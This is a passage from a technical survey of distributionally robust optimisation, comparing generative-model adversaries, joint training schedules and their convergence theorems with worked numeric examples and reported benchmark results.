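$$\max_\varphi\ \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}\big[e^{\ell(\theta,v)/\lambda}\log q_\varphi(v)\big],\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}\big[e^{\ell(\theta,v)/\lambda}\big].$$

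This is ordinary language-model training with more weight on hard examples. Michel and colleagues call the reversal "a rather crude approximation" because the two directions can have different solutions.

The classifier minimises $\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}\big[\tfrac{q_\varphi(v)}{q_{\varphi_0}(v)}\,\ell(\theta,v)\big]$, so it trains only on reweighted existing examples. The language model could generate new text, but the method doesn't use any. If it did, a poor adversary would make the classifier train on nonsense or mislabelled examples.

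In the running example, suppose the adversary is a normal distribution with its standard deviation fixed at $1.25$. With $\lambda=1$, training moves its mean from $0.33$ to $1.31$. The losses at $-1$, $0$ and $2$ then count $0.32$, $0.60$ and $2.09$ times as much as before, whereas the exact exponential weights would be $0.49$, $0.30$ and $2.21$. The point $-1$ gets less weight than $0$ despite its higher loss, because moving a bell curve to the right always lowers its left side. The form of the generative model limits which reweightings are possible, and examples that it treats as similar get similar weights.

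Other steps keep the training stable. The adversary starts at $\varphi_0$, where every weight is one, so the first update is the same as in ordinary training. The method estimates $Z$ from several recent batches, because one batch can miss rare examples with large weights. In a small test with two groups of points, one fifty times larger than the other, training without a limit on the adversary diverged. Accuracy on the worse group was 58.4% with an explicit KL limit and 64.3% with the relaxed objective, with standard deviations across runs of 9.3 and 1.3 points, respectively.

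The stopping rule mattered even more. Michel and colleagues saved adversaries throughout training, measured each classifier's weighted validation loss against them, and kept the classifier whose worst loss was lowest. They discarded adversaries with an estimated KL divergence above $\log 10$, the value for an adversary that puts all its weight on a tenth of the data.

In their main synthetic test, Michel and colleagues put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier could therefore do well by looking for the word. When they chose the stopping point by average accuracy, validation accuracy on the worst group was zero. Their stopping rule raised it to 32%, and a rule that used the true groups reached 51%.

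They also tested the method on two tweet datasets labelled for abusive language. They grouped the tweets by label and by an automatic estimate of the writer's dialect. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| Exponential weights | 28.1% | 54.1% | 17.5% |
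| Language-model adversary | 35.0% | 69.1% | 30.3% |
| Training with known groups | 67.7% | 74.5% | 55.2% |

The adversary did best among these methods when the groups were unknown, but on the reviews and the larger set of tweets its results varied by about ten points between runs. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 84% on the reviews and hardly changed on the tweets. Using group labels only on the validation data, to choose when to stop training, raised the result of ordinary training on the larger set of tweets to 34.1%. The adversary scored lower than that without such labels and reached 47.6% with them.

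Using a weaker language model as the adversary did not make the classifier worse. Michel and colleagues replaced the adversary with a small recurrent network that predicted text far less well (a perplexity of 227 instead of 50, where lower is better). Worst-group accuracy on the reviews was 43.7%, compared with 35.0% for the larger model. The benefit therefore came from giving useful weights to the training examples, which did not require the adversary to write realistic text.

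### Generating new objects from a latent space

For robots, new samples are easier to use because a simulator can test a policy on any object and return the true loss. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) uses a simulator this way in a method called DRAGEN. An autoencoder compresses each training environment, such as an object to grasp, into a short list of numbers $z$ and can decode new lists into new objects. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein-1 ball around the encoded training set.

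The simulator provides no gradients, so a second network learns to predict the policy's cost from the latent code $z$. DRAGEN changes each code $z_0$ by gradient ascent on the predicted cost minus $\lambda\|z-z_0\|$, decodes the result and adds the new object to the training set. It then retrains the policy, tests it on the enlarged set, and updates both networks for the next round. DRAGEN also limits how fast the predicted cost can change with $z$, so that distance in the latent space reflects differences in difficulty. Without this limit, a large move in the latent space could change an object's colour but not how hard it is to grasp.

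Ren and Majumdar found the number of ascent steps hard to tune, so they stop when the predicted cost has risen by 20% of its range over the data set. In practice, this rule, rather than the ball, sets the size of the shift, so codes can move different distances. The bound for a chosen radius therefore does not describe the resulting shifts.

In tests on real hardware, a robot arm tried to pick up 40 common objects using policies trained in simulation, three per method. DRAGEN's policies succeeded on 95% to 97.5% of the objects, compared with 90% for policies trained on randomly assembled shapes and 82.5% to 85% for policies trained without added objects.

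In a simulated task, policies had to balance a pendulum using its camera's view of a handwritten digit. They trained on digits from MNIST and were tested on USPS, a collection with different handwriting. For the digit 6, the normalised reward was $0.84$ with DRAGEN, $0.79$ without the limit on the cost predictor and $0.73$ with no added images. But on the digits 3 and 4, DRAGEN did about as well as adding textured noise.

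### Limiting the generator's training loss

GAS-DRO, which Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, introduced, does without a Wasserstein or KL ball. It accepts any generator whose training loss on the real data stays below a budget $c$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_\varphi}[\ell(\theta,v)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\varphi)\le c .$$

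The main version uses a diffusion model, which produces a sample by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To train one, we add noise to real data and ask a network to predict what was added:

$$J(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\sum_{t}w_t\,\|\nu_t-s_\varphi(x_t,t)\|^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the data point after $t$ steps of noise, $\nu_t$ is the noise, $s_\varphi$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ is a fixed weight. Their earlier method, D-DRO (Wen and Yang, 2025, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*), had the same constraint but used only diffusion models.

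The justification is a bound on a KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q_\varphi)\le J(\varphi)+R+C .$$

The terms $R$ and $C$ do not depend on the generator's adjustable parameters. KL DRO limits $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, which rules out new points. This approach limits $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ instead, which is infinite if $Q$ leaves out anything that $P$ contains. The generator must therefore cover the real data, but it may also produce samples unlike any in that data.

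This freedom can be large. Suppose the generator in the running example is a normal distribution, $J$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the data, and the budget is $0.1$ above the lowest possible $J$. Going from the best-fitting generator to the worst one within the budget raises the mean from $0.33$ to $0.61$ and the standard deviation from $1.25$ to $1.73$, which roughly doubles the average loss from $0.83$ to $1.68$.

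Now suppose the generator can also draw 91% of its samples from the fitted normal distribution and place the other 9% at $100$. This raises $J$ by at most $-\log 0.91$, about $0.094$, so the generator stays within the budget, but the average loss is now about $451$. Placing the 9% at $1{,}000$ would also stay within the budget. The budget keeps samples realistic only if the network cannot easily produce such outliers.

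Wen and Yang's experiments restrict the generator further. For speed, they adjust only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 denoising steps, after the earlier steps have largely set the sample's overall shape. In their image experiment, they generate training images by decoding points close to the codes of real images. These restrictions may contribute as much as the budget to keeping the samples realistic.

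### Alternating updates and the convergence theorem

GAS-DRO turns the budget into a price $\mu$ and alternates between the generator and the predictor:

1. Adjust the generator to raise its samples' average loss minus $\mu J(\varphi)$.
2. Raise $\mu$ if $J(\varphi)$ exceeds the budget and lower it otherwise. Repeat both steps several times.
3. Generate a data set from the resulting model, train the predictor on it, and start again.

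The first step uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. It treats the denoising steps as actions and the predictor's loss on the finished sample as the reward. Training makes denoising steps that led to high-loss samples more likely, but limits the effect of each update. The method needs only the value of the loss, whereas the pointwise search and FlowDRO need its gradient with respect to the sample.

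Wen and Yang prove that, after $K$ rounds of the first two steps, the average shortfall from the worst generator within the budget shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$. The average amount by which $J$ exceeds the budget shrinks at least as fast, although $J$ can still exceed the budget in individual rounds.

The proof assumes that every generator update finds the exact maximum for the current $\mu$. It therefore covers how $\mu$ is adjusted but not how the network is trained, which is the hard part. An exact maximum also may not exist. For the normal generator in the running example, the average loss grows with the square of the standard deviation while $J$ grows only with its logarithm, so the penalised objective has no upper limit for any value of $\mu$.

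A second theorem shows that if the loss is bounded and smooth in $\theta$, training the predictor approaches a stationary point of a smoothed version of the robust objective, up to errors from the inner search and from using finitely many samples. A stationary point need not be the best predictor. The theorem's worst case is also limited to distributions the generator can represent. If the true worst case lies a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ from the nearest such distribution, the error bound grows by $\Gamma$ times the largest rate at which the loss changes with the data.

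### Forecasts for other regions and digits in other handwriting

The main experiment forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity, meaning the emissions per unit of power. Wen and Yang trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. They tested on 14 other sets from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom, each covering one year in one region. The table gives the mean squared error over all 14 sets and on the worst of them.

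| Training method | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Language-model method, with a diffusion model | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Ordinary training with added diffusion samples | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every set. Wen and Yang got about three fifths of its average improvement over ordinary training by adding samples from a diffusion model without looking for a worst case. The rest is a better measure of what the adversary contributes than the full improvement. They don't report how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

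The average error also depended on the budget. It was lowest at about $c=0.015$ and rose on either side, because a smaller budget kept the generator too close to the training data and a larger one allowed irrelevant distributions.

Using a diffusion model mattered less. With a variational autoencoder (VAE), a simpler generator that decodes random codes into samples, GAS-DRO had an average error of $0.0168$. Its worst error, $0.0463$, was lower than with the diffusion model. Training took 494 seconds with the VAE, 1,897 with the diffusion model, and 143 with ordinary training.

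For images, Wen and Yang used only the VAE. They trained a classifier on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested it on MNIST and USPS, each clean and with three kinds of corruption. GAS-DRO averaged 71.5% accuracy over the eight test sets, compared with 68.3% for DRAGEN and 62.0% for ordinary training. On clean USPS digits, GAS-DRO scored 71.8%, DRAGEN 64.1% and ordinary training 60.2%. On clean MNIST, GAS-DRO scored 85.3%, slightly below ordinary training at 85.6%. The classifier had only eight hidden units, so these results may not carry over to the much larger networks now in use.

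### Changing the generator's parameters directly

A generator can also be limited without measuring anything on the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, start from a generator $G_{\hat\varphi}$ that turns noise $z$ into scenarios, and they allow every parameter setting within a distance $\rho$ of the fitted one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\varphi-\hat\varphi\|\le\rho}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(\theta,G_\varphi(z_i)\big).$$

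When $\rho$ is small, the algorithm takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, updates the decision, and repeats. When $\rho is larger, it alternates small steps for the generator with larger ones for the decision. Both versions reuse the same noise throughout.

The radius limits the network's parameters, so its effect depends on how the network is parameterized. In the running example, the generator $a+bz$ has $a=0.33$ and $b=1.25$, and the highest average loss with $\rho=0.3$ is $1.27$. The same generator can also be written as $a+10b'z$ with $b'=0.125$. The fitted samples are identical, but the same radius now allows a standard deviation of about $4.2$ and an average loss of $9.1$. FlowDRO avoids this problem because it penalizes how far the samples themselves move.

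Zhang and Li prove that, with high probability, the computed worst-case loss plus a sampling error is an upper bound on the true expected loss. The sampling error does not grow with the number of generator parameters. The proof needs the sample average to be accurate only at the parameter setting that is truly worst for a given decision, since the computed maximum is at least as high as the sample average there. But the guarantee assumes that some generator within the radius reproduces the true distribution exactly, which nobody can check for a real market.

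One test of the method used share portfolios and a generative adversarial network that simulates the next day's returns from the previous ten days. A second generator stood in for the real market, so the true value of each portfolio was known. Ordinary optimisation estimated its portfolio's utility (a score that rewards return and penalises risk) at $0.0103$, but the true value was $0.0045$. Robust optimisation estimated its portfolio's utility at $0.0028$, and the true value was again $0.0045$. The robust estimate was closer to the true value, though too low instead of too high, and the method did not improve true utility.

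Each run on real prices used ten randomly chosen shares and a 100-day test period. Averaged over 19 runs, the robust portfolio's daily returns had a standard deviation of 1.34%, compared with 1.86% for the ordinary one, and its largest fall from a peak was 10.2% instead of 14.8%. Its average daily return was 0.057%, compared with 0.051% for the ordinary portfolio, but this difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. The results are therefore evidence that the method lowers risk, but not that it raises returns. Zhang and Li compared the method only with its non-robust version, so a simpler way of spreading the money might have reduced risk as much.

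### Is realism guaranteed?

| Method | What the constraint limits | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | KL divergence from the data | Text that is impossible under $P$ | Heavy weight on a few examples |
| Ren and Majumdar | Movement in the latent space | Codes far from the training set, on average | Anything the decoder makes of nearby codes |
| Wen and Yang | Training loss on real data | Generators that stop covering the real data | A share of samples unlike the data |
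| Zhang and Li | Change in the generator's parameters | Generators with very different parameters | Anything that nearby parameters produce |

Only the language-model method guarantees realistic training examples, because it uses real examples instead of generating new ones. The other methods use a network trained on real data to encourage realistic samples, but don't guarantee that any single sample will be realistic.

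Ren and Majumdar acknowledge that an autoencoder is strictly a model for representing data, not generating it, so nothing ensures that a point between training codes decodes to a plausible object. As evidence that DRAGEN's objects are plausible, they note that these look more like real objects than randomly assembled shapes do. The training results are consistent with this. Adding random shapes lowered the reward on the training objects from $0.89$ to $0.87$, while adding DRAGEN's objects raised it to $0.91$.

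Wen and Yang attribute GAS-DRO's success to adversarial distributions that are both strong and realistic, but they compare methods by prediction error and do not measure how realistic the generated sequences or images are. A lower error on new regions fits their explanation, but moderately unrealistic samples could also produce it by discouraging the predictor from relying on details of the training set.

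All these methods also depend on the original generator. Zhang and Li checked each generator before optimising and excluded a run on real prices in which the generator had failed to learn a usable distribution. Most generators within a small radius of such a generator would also be bad, so a low worst-case loss among them would not be evidence of safety.

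## How are the classifier and the worst case trained together?

Worst-case samples are computed for a particular classifier, so they become slightly out of date whenever $\theta$ changes. Training both together therefore requires choosing how accurately to solve the inner maximisation before each update to the classifier.

One option is a double loop, which solves the inner maximisation almost completely, takes one step in $\theta$ and starts again. The Wasserstein robust method of Sinha and colleagues works this way. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) uses the same approach for data that arrive over time. In each round, a subroutine finds a nearly worst-case distribution, and the learner then takes one step to reduce its loss under that distribution. The error bound has a separate term for the subroutine's inaccuracy.

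In the running example with $\gamma=1/2$, the worst-case position of a data point $x$ is $2x-\theta$. These positions average $2/3-\theta$, and the average slope of the loss in $\theta$ at these positions is $2\theta-2/3$. With a step size of $1/4$, each classifier step halves the distance from $\theta$ to $1/3$. Starting at $0$, $\theta$ moves through $0.17$, $0.25$ and $0.29$, and comes within $0.01$ of $1/3$ after six steps. If each inner search takes 15 ascent steps, each point moves 90 times over those six classifier steps.

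### One step for each side

The alternative is a single loop, which moves the points and the classifier once each and never waits for either to finish. Cheng and colleagues do this with gradient descent-ascent (GDA). They keep one moving copy $v_i$ of each data point $x_i$, starting at $v_i=x_i$, and repeat

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\eta\Big[\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v_i)-\frac1\gamma(v_i-x_i)\Big],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,v_i),$$

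where $B$ is a batch of $m$ data points, and $\eta$ and $\tau$ are the step sizes. Both updates use the old values of $\theta$ and $v_i$. A point outside the batch keeps its position, so it lags behind the classifier until its next turn.

In the running example, the updates become $v_i\leftarrow v_i+\eta(2x_i-\theta-v_i)$ and $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\tau(\bar v-\theta)$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the moving points. The table uses $\eta=1/2$ and $\tau=1/4$, and every batch contains all three points.

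| Updates | $\theta$ | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1, 0, 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −1.50, 0, 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −1.79, −0.04, 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −2.13, −0.20, 3.68 |
| 6 | 0.37 | −2.30, −0.31, 3.65 |
| 10 | 0.34 | −2.35, −0.35, 3.65 |
| Limit | 1/3 | −7/3, −1/3, 11/3 |

After four updates $\theta$ is very close to the solution, but the points are still moving, and they pull it past $1/3$ before it returns. $\theta$ settles within $0.01$ of the solution after ten updates, so the points have moved ten times instead of 90.

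At the solution, $\theta$ and the worst-case points are each optimal given the other. Each point is at $2x_i-\theta$, its worst position for $\theta=1/3$, and the three moved points average $1/3$, so that is the best $\theta$ for them. Their average loss is $3.11$, four times the $0.78$ that the same $\theta$ has on the original data. Ordinary training still gives the same $\theta$, because the worst case stretches the data away from $\theta$ on both sides without changing the mean. Worst-case samples can therefore look alarming, and correctly indicate a much higher loss, without giving any reason to change the decision.

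GDA can also fail to converge. With both step sizes equal to $1$, each variable moves to its best response to the other's previous value, and $\theta$ cycles through $0$, $1/3$, $2/3$, $1/3$ indefinitely. Smaller steps prevent this, and much of the convergence theory is about how small they must be.

### A network that copies the moving points

The moving points give worst-case positions only for the training data. To cover new inputs, Cheng and colleagues train a second network, $T_\varphi$, to reproduce the moves by minimising the matching loss

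$$\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\|T_\varphi(x_i)-v_i\|^2 .$$

The copying network is trained by ordinary regression, with the original data points as inputs and their current worst-case positions as targets. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, because one model learns from the outputs of another procedure. Training the network doesn't require gradients through the classifier or through a simulated path of motion, both of which FlowDRO needs.

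The network trains alongside GDA, with one or more updates after every batch. In the running example, the pairs at the solution lie on the line $2x-1/3$, so a network that learned this line would map a new observation of $3$ to $5.67$. After only four GDA updates, the three points already lie on the line $1.94x-0.20$, which maps $3$ to $5.62$, so targets can be useful while they are still moving. For images, the network computes a change to add to the input. This change is initially zero, so the network's outputs start at the original images, just as the moving points start at the original data.

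But copying adds its own errors. The matching loss penalizes misses of the same length equally in every direction, even though some lower the classifier's loss much more than others. It also encourages the network to average nearby targets. Suppose GDA moves two nearly identical device readings, on either side of $0$, to the opposite failure thresholds, $-3$ and $3$. A smooth network that cannot separate the readings minimizes the squared error by sending both to about $0$, where the device works normally. And since the network only learns where GDA put the points, any point stuck at a poor local peak becomes a poor target.

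### What the convergence theorems promise

Cheng and colleagues prove several theorems about GDA, all with the same form of guarantee. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, GDA reaches a model at which the gradient of the objective has length at most $\varepsilon$, within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by four. The model that meets the tolerance need not be the last one GDA produces.

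Such a point is called near-stationary. A small gradient means small changes to $\theta$ would barely improve the penalised robust objective, but a quite different $\theta$ might still be much better. The theorems do not bound the classifier's error rate or its distance from the best robust classifier.

Every theorem assumes a smooth loss, whose gradient changes by at most $l_0$ per unit of change in $\theta$ and $v$ together. The theorem closest to the min-max problem also needs a condition on the search for each worst-case point. Write $h(v)$ for the loss minus the transport cost. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires a single best $v$ and a constant $\mu>0$ such that

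$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(v)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(\max h-h(v)\big)\qquad\text{for every }v.$$

The slope of the score can therefore be zero only where the score is at its maximum, and it must be steeper where the score is further below that maximum. The score need not be concave. When $\gamma<1/L$, where $L$ is again the limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data point, the condition holds with $\mu=1/\gamma-L$.

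The bound on the number of steps is proportional to $\kappa^2 l/\varepsilon^2$, where $l=l_0+1/\gamma$ and $\kappa=l/\mu$. In the running example $l_0=2$, so at $\gamma=1/2$ we have $l=4$, $\mu=1$ and $\kappa=4$, and $\kappa^2l$ is $64$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\mu$ falls to $0.11$ and $\kappa^2l$ rises to about $2{,}400$. A weaker penalty can therefore make the bound much larger even while the inner problem still has a single peak. The theory also requires the classifier's step to be smaller than the points' step by a factor of about $\kappa^2$, which is $16$ at $\gamma=1/2$, although a factor of two was enough in the table above.

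The theory of Cheng and colleagues applies only where its assumptions hold, although they say it covers all values of $\gamma$. One of these assumptions, the PL condition, rules out many cases with weak penalties. In the earlier example with the loss $v+2\sin v$ and $\gamma=10$, the slope is zero at a local peak more than $3$ lower than the highest one, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition. In the running example with $\gamma\ge1$, the points go to infinity, so no theorem can guarantee convergence.

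A second theorem drops the PL condition and reverses the order of the problem. The task is now to find the distribution whose best classifier has the highest penalised loss, which amounts to letting the model retrain after every shift. The two orders can have different solutions, although they agree in the running example. The theorem requires the loss, averaged over the moved points, to curve upwards in $\theta$ for every possible $\theta$ and at every step of the run. The squared loss in the running example always meets this requirement. It is hard to justify for a neural network, and nobody can confirm it before the run because it depends on the path the algorithm takes.

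The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate is not directly comparable with the $\varrho^{-6}$ that Wang proves for Sinkhorn DRO, because Wang counts gradient evaluations at randomly drawn samples, while Cheng and colleagues count whole steps that use exact averages over $P$. Wang also notes that no method can beat $\varrho^{-4}$ for general non-convex problems with random gradients, so we should not expect the faster rate to hold with small batches.

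### Averaging over the whole run

An earlier method, from *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023), has a stronger guarantee but requires more demanding conditions. It also moves the model and the data together, but represents both with many weighted particles. The model is a network with one hidden layer, and each of its particles is a hidden unit. Each data point has several particles, which are its possible worst-case positions. Weight shifts toward the hidden units that best reduce the training objective and the data positions that most increase it.

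The method returns averages over the whole run rather than the final positions, which can help when the positions never settle. In the running example, the values cycle endlessly through $0$, $1/3$, $2/3$ and $1/3$, but their average is $1/3$, the correct answer.

García Trillos and García Trillos prove that after a long enough run the averages form an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own. The averaged model's robust objective is then within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small gradient. The proof relies on the output of such a network being an average over its hidden units, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution of units.

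The theorem describes infinitely many particles, gives no convergence rate, and assumes that the particles initially cover the whole space of possible data and parameters. Covering a space of images is infeasible because it has thousands of dimensions. If the penalty for moving data is large enough, the adversary's particles may start anywhere, provided the model learns slowly enough relative to them. The model's particles must still initially cover the whole parameter space. As in the theory of GDA, the assumptions are easiest to satisfy when the adversary is weak.

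### A regression test with 200 points

Cheng and colleagues compared the two schedules on 200 points drawn uniformly from a square. The true response was a round bump centred on the origin, and the model predicted it with a fixed nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the coordinates. Such a model cannot fit that shape, so the test can only show how quickly the solvers converge.

The double loop found each worst-case point with BFGS, a standard solver that estimates curvature from earlier gradients. Both methods started from the same values and stopped when the gradients for the model and for the points were below $0.00001$. At $\gamma=0.5$ they reached the same solution, with these costs:

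| Method | Model updates | Gradient evaluations for the points |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 751 | 751 |
| Double loop | 752 | 1,078 |

GDA used 30% fewer gradient evaluations for the points. Each method also computes one gradient for the model per update, and if a model gradient takes as much compute as a point gradient, the overall reduction is about 18%. This count leaves out any extra loss evaluations BFGS may make. At $\gamma=1$ the two methods again took almost the same number of updates, 640 and 643, and GDA again used fewer gradients.

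The saving is much smaller than in the running example because the double loop started each search from the previous worst-case positions, which soon needed little correction. A search took up to eight gradient evaluations early on, but the average later fell towards one, so a double loop with these warm starts ends up working almost like a single loop.

Changing the step sizes had a larger effect. In separate runs, Cheng and colleagues doubled the model's step size to $0.4$ and halved the points' step size to $0.2$. GDA then converged in 373 updates at $\gamma=0.5$, 315 at $\gamma=1$ and 240 at $\gamma=2$. The reversed theorem covers this setting, where the model has the larger step. They computed the averaged curvature numerically and found it positive in every case they observed, so the assumption has some support here. They also suggest that the strict separation into a fast side and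 a slow side may be needed only for the proof.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

For images, Cheng and colleagues ran GDA in a compressed space. A VAE encoded each MNIST digit as 32 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph as 256, and GDA moved the points by changing these numbers. The classifier, a small network with two hidden layers, took these codes as input rather than the pixels. They trained it in the ordinary way before starting GDA.

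The MNIST experiments used 1,000 images, with $\gamma=8$ and batches of 100 to 1,000. After a short warm-up, the gradients and the matching loss fell steadily at every batch size. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, sped this up. With batches of 500, the run lasted 20,000 updates, so each image moved 10,000 times. The CIFAR-10 run used 2,000 images with the same batch size and number of updates, and it converged similarly.

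These runs fall well outside the theory, which covers neither momentum nor small batches. They also used the same step size for the points and the classifier. Setting $\gamma=8$ guarantees a single peak only if the slope of the loss changes by at most $1/8$ per unit of distance in the compressed space, and the paper gives no estimate of how fast it changes.

Cheng and colleagues then applied the copying network to test images not used in GDA. When decoded back into pictures, the digits gradually turned into shapes resembling other digits, and the photographs also changed in recognisable ways. Each moved test digit changed in a similar way to its nearest neighbour in the training set, which is reasonable evidence that the network did more than memorise the training positions. But they chose the digits that changed most in each of five classes, so the pictures do not show a typical result.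 Similar pictures also do not prove that the new positions are the worst ones.

The paper reports gradient sizes, the matching loss and pictures for these classifiers, but no error rate after training, with or without an attack. The class labels beside the pictures come from the original classifier, before GDA. Mistakes in those labels show that the samples can fool the original classifier, but they don't show whether the trained one resists them. The image experiments therefore support the claims that GDA converges and that a network can imitate its moves, but they are not evidence that joint training makes a classifier more robust.

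### A charge for sudden jumps

Zhu, Zhu and Xie propose an alternating method that makes the worst case change gradually. They compute each new worst-case distribution with a modified Jordan-Kinderlehrer-Otto (JKO) scheme, which builds a path of distributions by charging each one for its distance from the one before. With the penalty used here, a step is

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\ell(\theta_k,v)]-\frac{1}{2\gamma}W_2(P,Q)^2-\frac{1}{2s}W_2(Q_k,Q)^2 .$$

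The last part, the proximal term, keeps the worst case near its previous position, whereas the usual penalty keeps it near the data. With a smaller $s$, the worst case moves less in each update. The method then updates the classifier against $Q_{k+1}$ and repeats both steps.

Without the term, an extreme form of alternation can cycle forever, even when each step is solved exactly. Suppose that in the running example we move the points all the way to their worst positions, refit $\theta$ completely to those points, and repeat. From $\theta=0$, the points move to $-2$, $0$ and $4$, and refitting sets $\theta$ to their average, $2/3$. The points then move to $-8/3$, $-2/3$ and $10/3$, whose average returns $\theta$ to $0$.

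With the proximal term and $s=1$, each point moves only halfway from its current position to its worst-case position. The first round gives points at $-1.5$, $0$ and $3$, and $\theta=0.5$. The second gives points at $-2$, $-0.25$ and $3.25$, and $\theta=1/3$. After that, $\theta$ stays at $1/3$ while the points converge to $-7/3$, $-1/3$ and $11/3$. Smaller classifier steps would also have stopped the oscillation, as a step size of $1/4$ did in the double loop at the start of this section.

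The proximal term also makes each inner problem easier, because it adds curvature. A step has a single peak whenever $1/\gamma+1/s>L$, so a small enough $s$ guarantees one even when the penalty is weak. The steps can still end at a poor local maximum. With the loss $v+2\sin v$, $\gamma=10$ and $s=0.5$, every step from $0$ has a single peak, but the steps lead to $1.98$, the same local maximum where plain gradient ascent stopped. Zhu, Zhu and Xie call their method's convergence global, which in optimisation usually means that a method converges from any starting point, not that it finds the best solution.

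Cheng and colleagues use a similar term in a theorem for losses that are neither convex in $\theta$ nor concave in the data. Instead of a gradient step, the points move part of the way towards the solution of a proximal problem, while the classifier still takes an ordinary gradient step. The theorem needs the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_{\theta\theta}+\ell_{\theta v}\Big(\big(\tfrac1s+\tfrac1\gamma\big)I-\ell_{vv}\Big)^{-1}\ell_{v\theta}\Big]$$

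to be positive definite with a fixed margin throughout the run, where the subscripts denote second derivatives at the proximal positions. The first part is the loss's own curvature in $\theta$. The second part measures how strongly the classifier and the points affect each other, and it can compensate where the first is negative. In the running example with $s=1$ the two parts are $1$ and $1/2$. Cheng and colleagues prove the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for this method, counted in proximal steps, each of which is a small optimisation problem of its own. They ran no experiments with it.

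## Do classifiers trained on worst-case samples become more robust?

A robust classifier stays accurate when its inputs change, and researchers test for this in three ways. They attack the classifier by searching for the input changes that harm it most. They apply common corruptions, such as blur or noise, that are not tailored to the classifier. They also test it under natural shifts, using data from another place, period or population.

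A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the running example, suppose $-1$ and $0$ belong to a low class and $2$ to a high class, and a classifier puts every value above some threshold in the high class. The table gives its accuracy at two thresholds.

| Test | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | 100% | 100% |
| Attack that moves each point by up to 0.8 | 67% | 100% |
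| Attack that moves each point by up to 1.2 | 67% | 33% |
| Random noise of +0.8 or −0.8 | 83% | 100% |
| Every point falls by 1.2 | 100% | 67% |

Training on worst cases within a distance of $0.8$ would rule out the threshold $0.3$, because an attack can move the point at $0$ past the threshold to $0.8$. A threshold of $1$ withstands both that attack and the noise, but it does worse than $0.3$ against the larger attack and the downward shift. Whether worst-case training makes a classifier more robust therefore depends on the kind and size of the change.

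### WRM on handwritten digits

Sinha and colleagues tested WRM, their pointwise method, on MNIST with a small image classifier. They compared it with ordinary training and with three kinds of adversarial training, which used PGD, the fast gradient method (which changes each image in a single step), and a version of the fast gradient method that repeats the step. They used the distance that WRM moved the images as the limit for the three adversarial methods.

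All five classifiers labelled at least 99% of the clean test images correctly, so training for robustness reduced accuracy only slightly here. PGD attacks then changed the test images, with a limit on either the Euclidean size of the change or the largest change to any pixel. Every adversarially trained classifier made fewer errors on these images than the ordinary one, and the classifier trained with WRM made the fewest. The test was fair to the other methods in one respect, because WRM's own search uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, so its training had not prepared it for these attacks.

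When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty to train against larger changes, WRM and the other methods became harder to tell apart. Overall, WRM matched or beat the others against changes too small to notice but did worse against large ones. It fell behind most when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel. WRM penalizes Euclidean distance, and an adversary under that penalty tends to concentrate its changes on a few influential pixels. Training on these samples may therefore do little to prepare the classifier for an attack that changes every pixel.

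Later results for WRM are mixed. In Xu and Zhu's tests of their gradient-flow samplers, WRM helped against attacks on CIFAR-10 but did slightly worse than ordinary training under the strongest Euclidean attack on MNIST.

### What the training changes in a classifier

For a strong penalty, a short calculation shows why training on worst-case samples can help. Close to a data point $x$ the loss is nearly linear, with slope $g=\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)$ at $v=x$. The best move is then $\gamma g$, which raises the loss by $\gamma\|g\|^2$ and costs half of that. So the quantity that training minimises is approximately

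$$\ell(\theta,x)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

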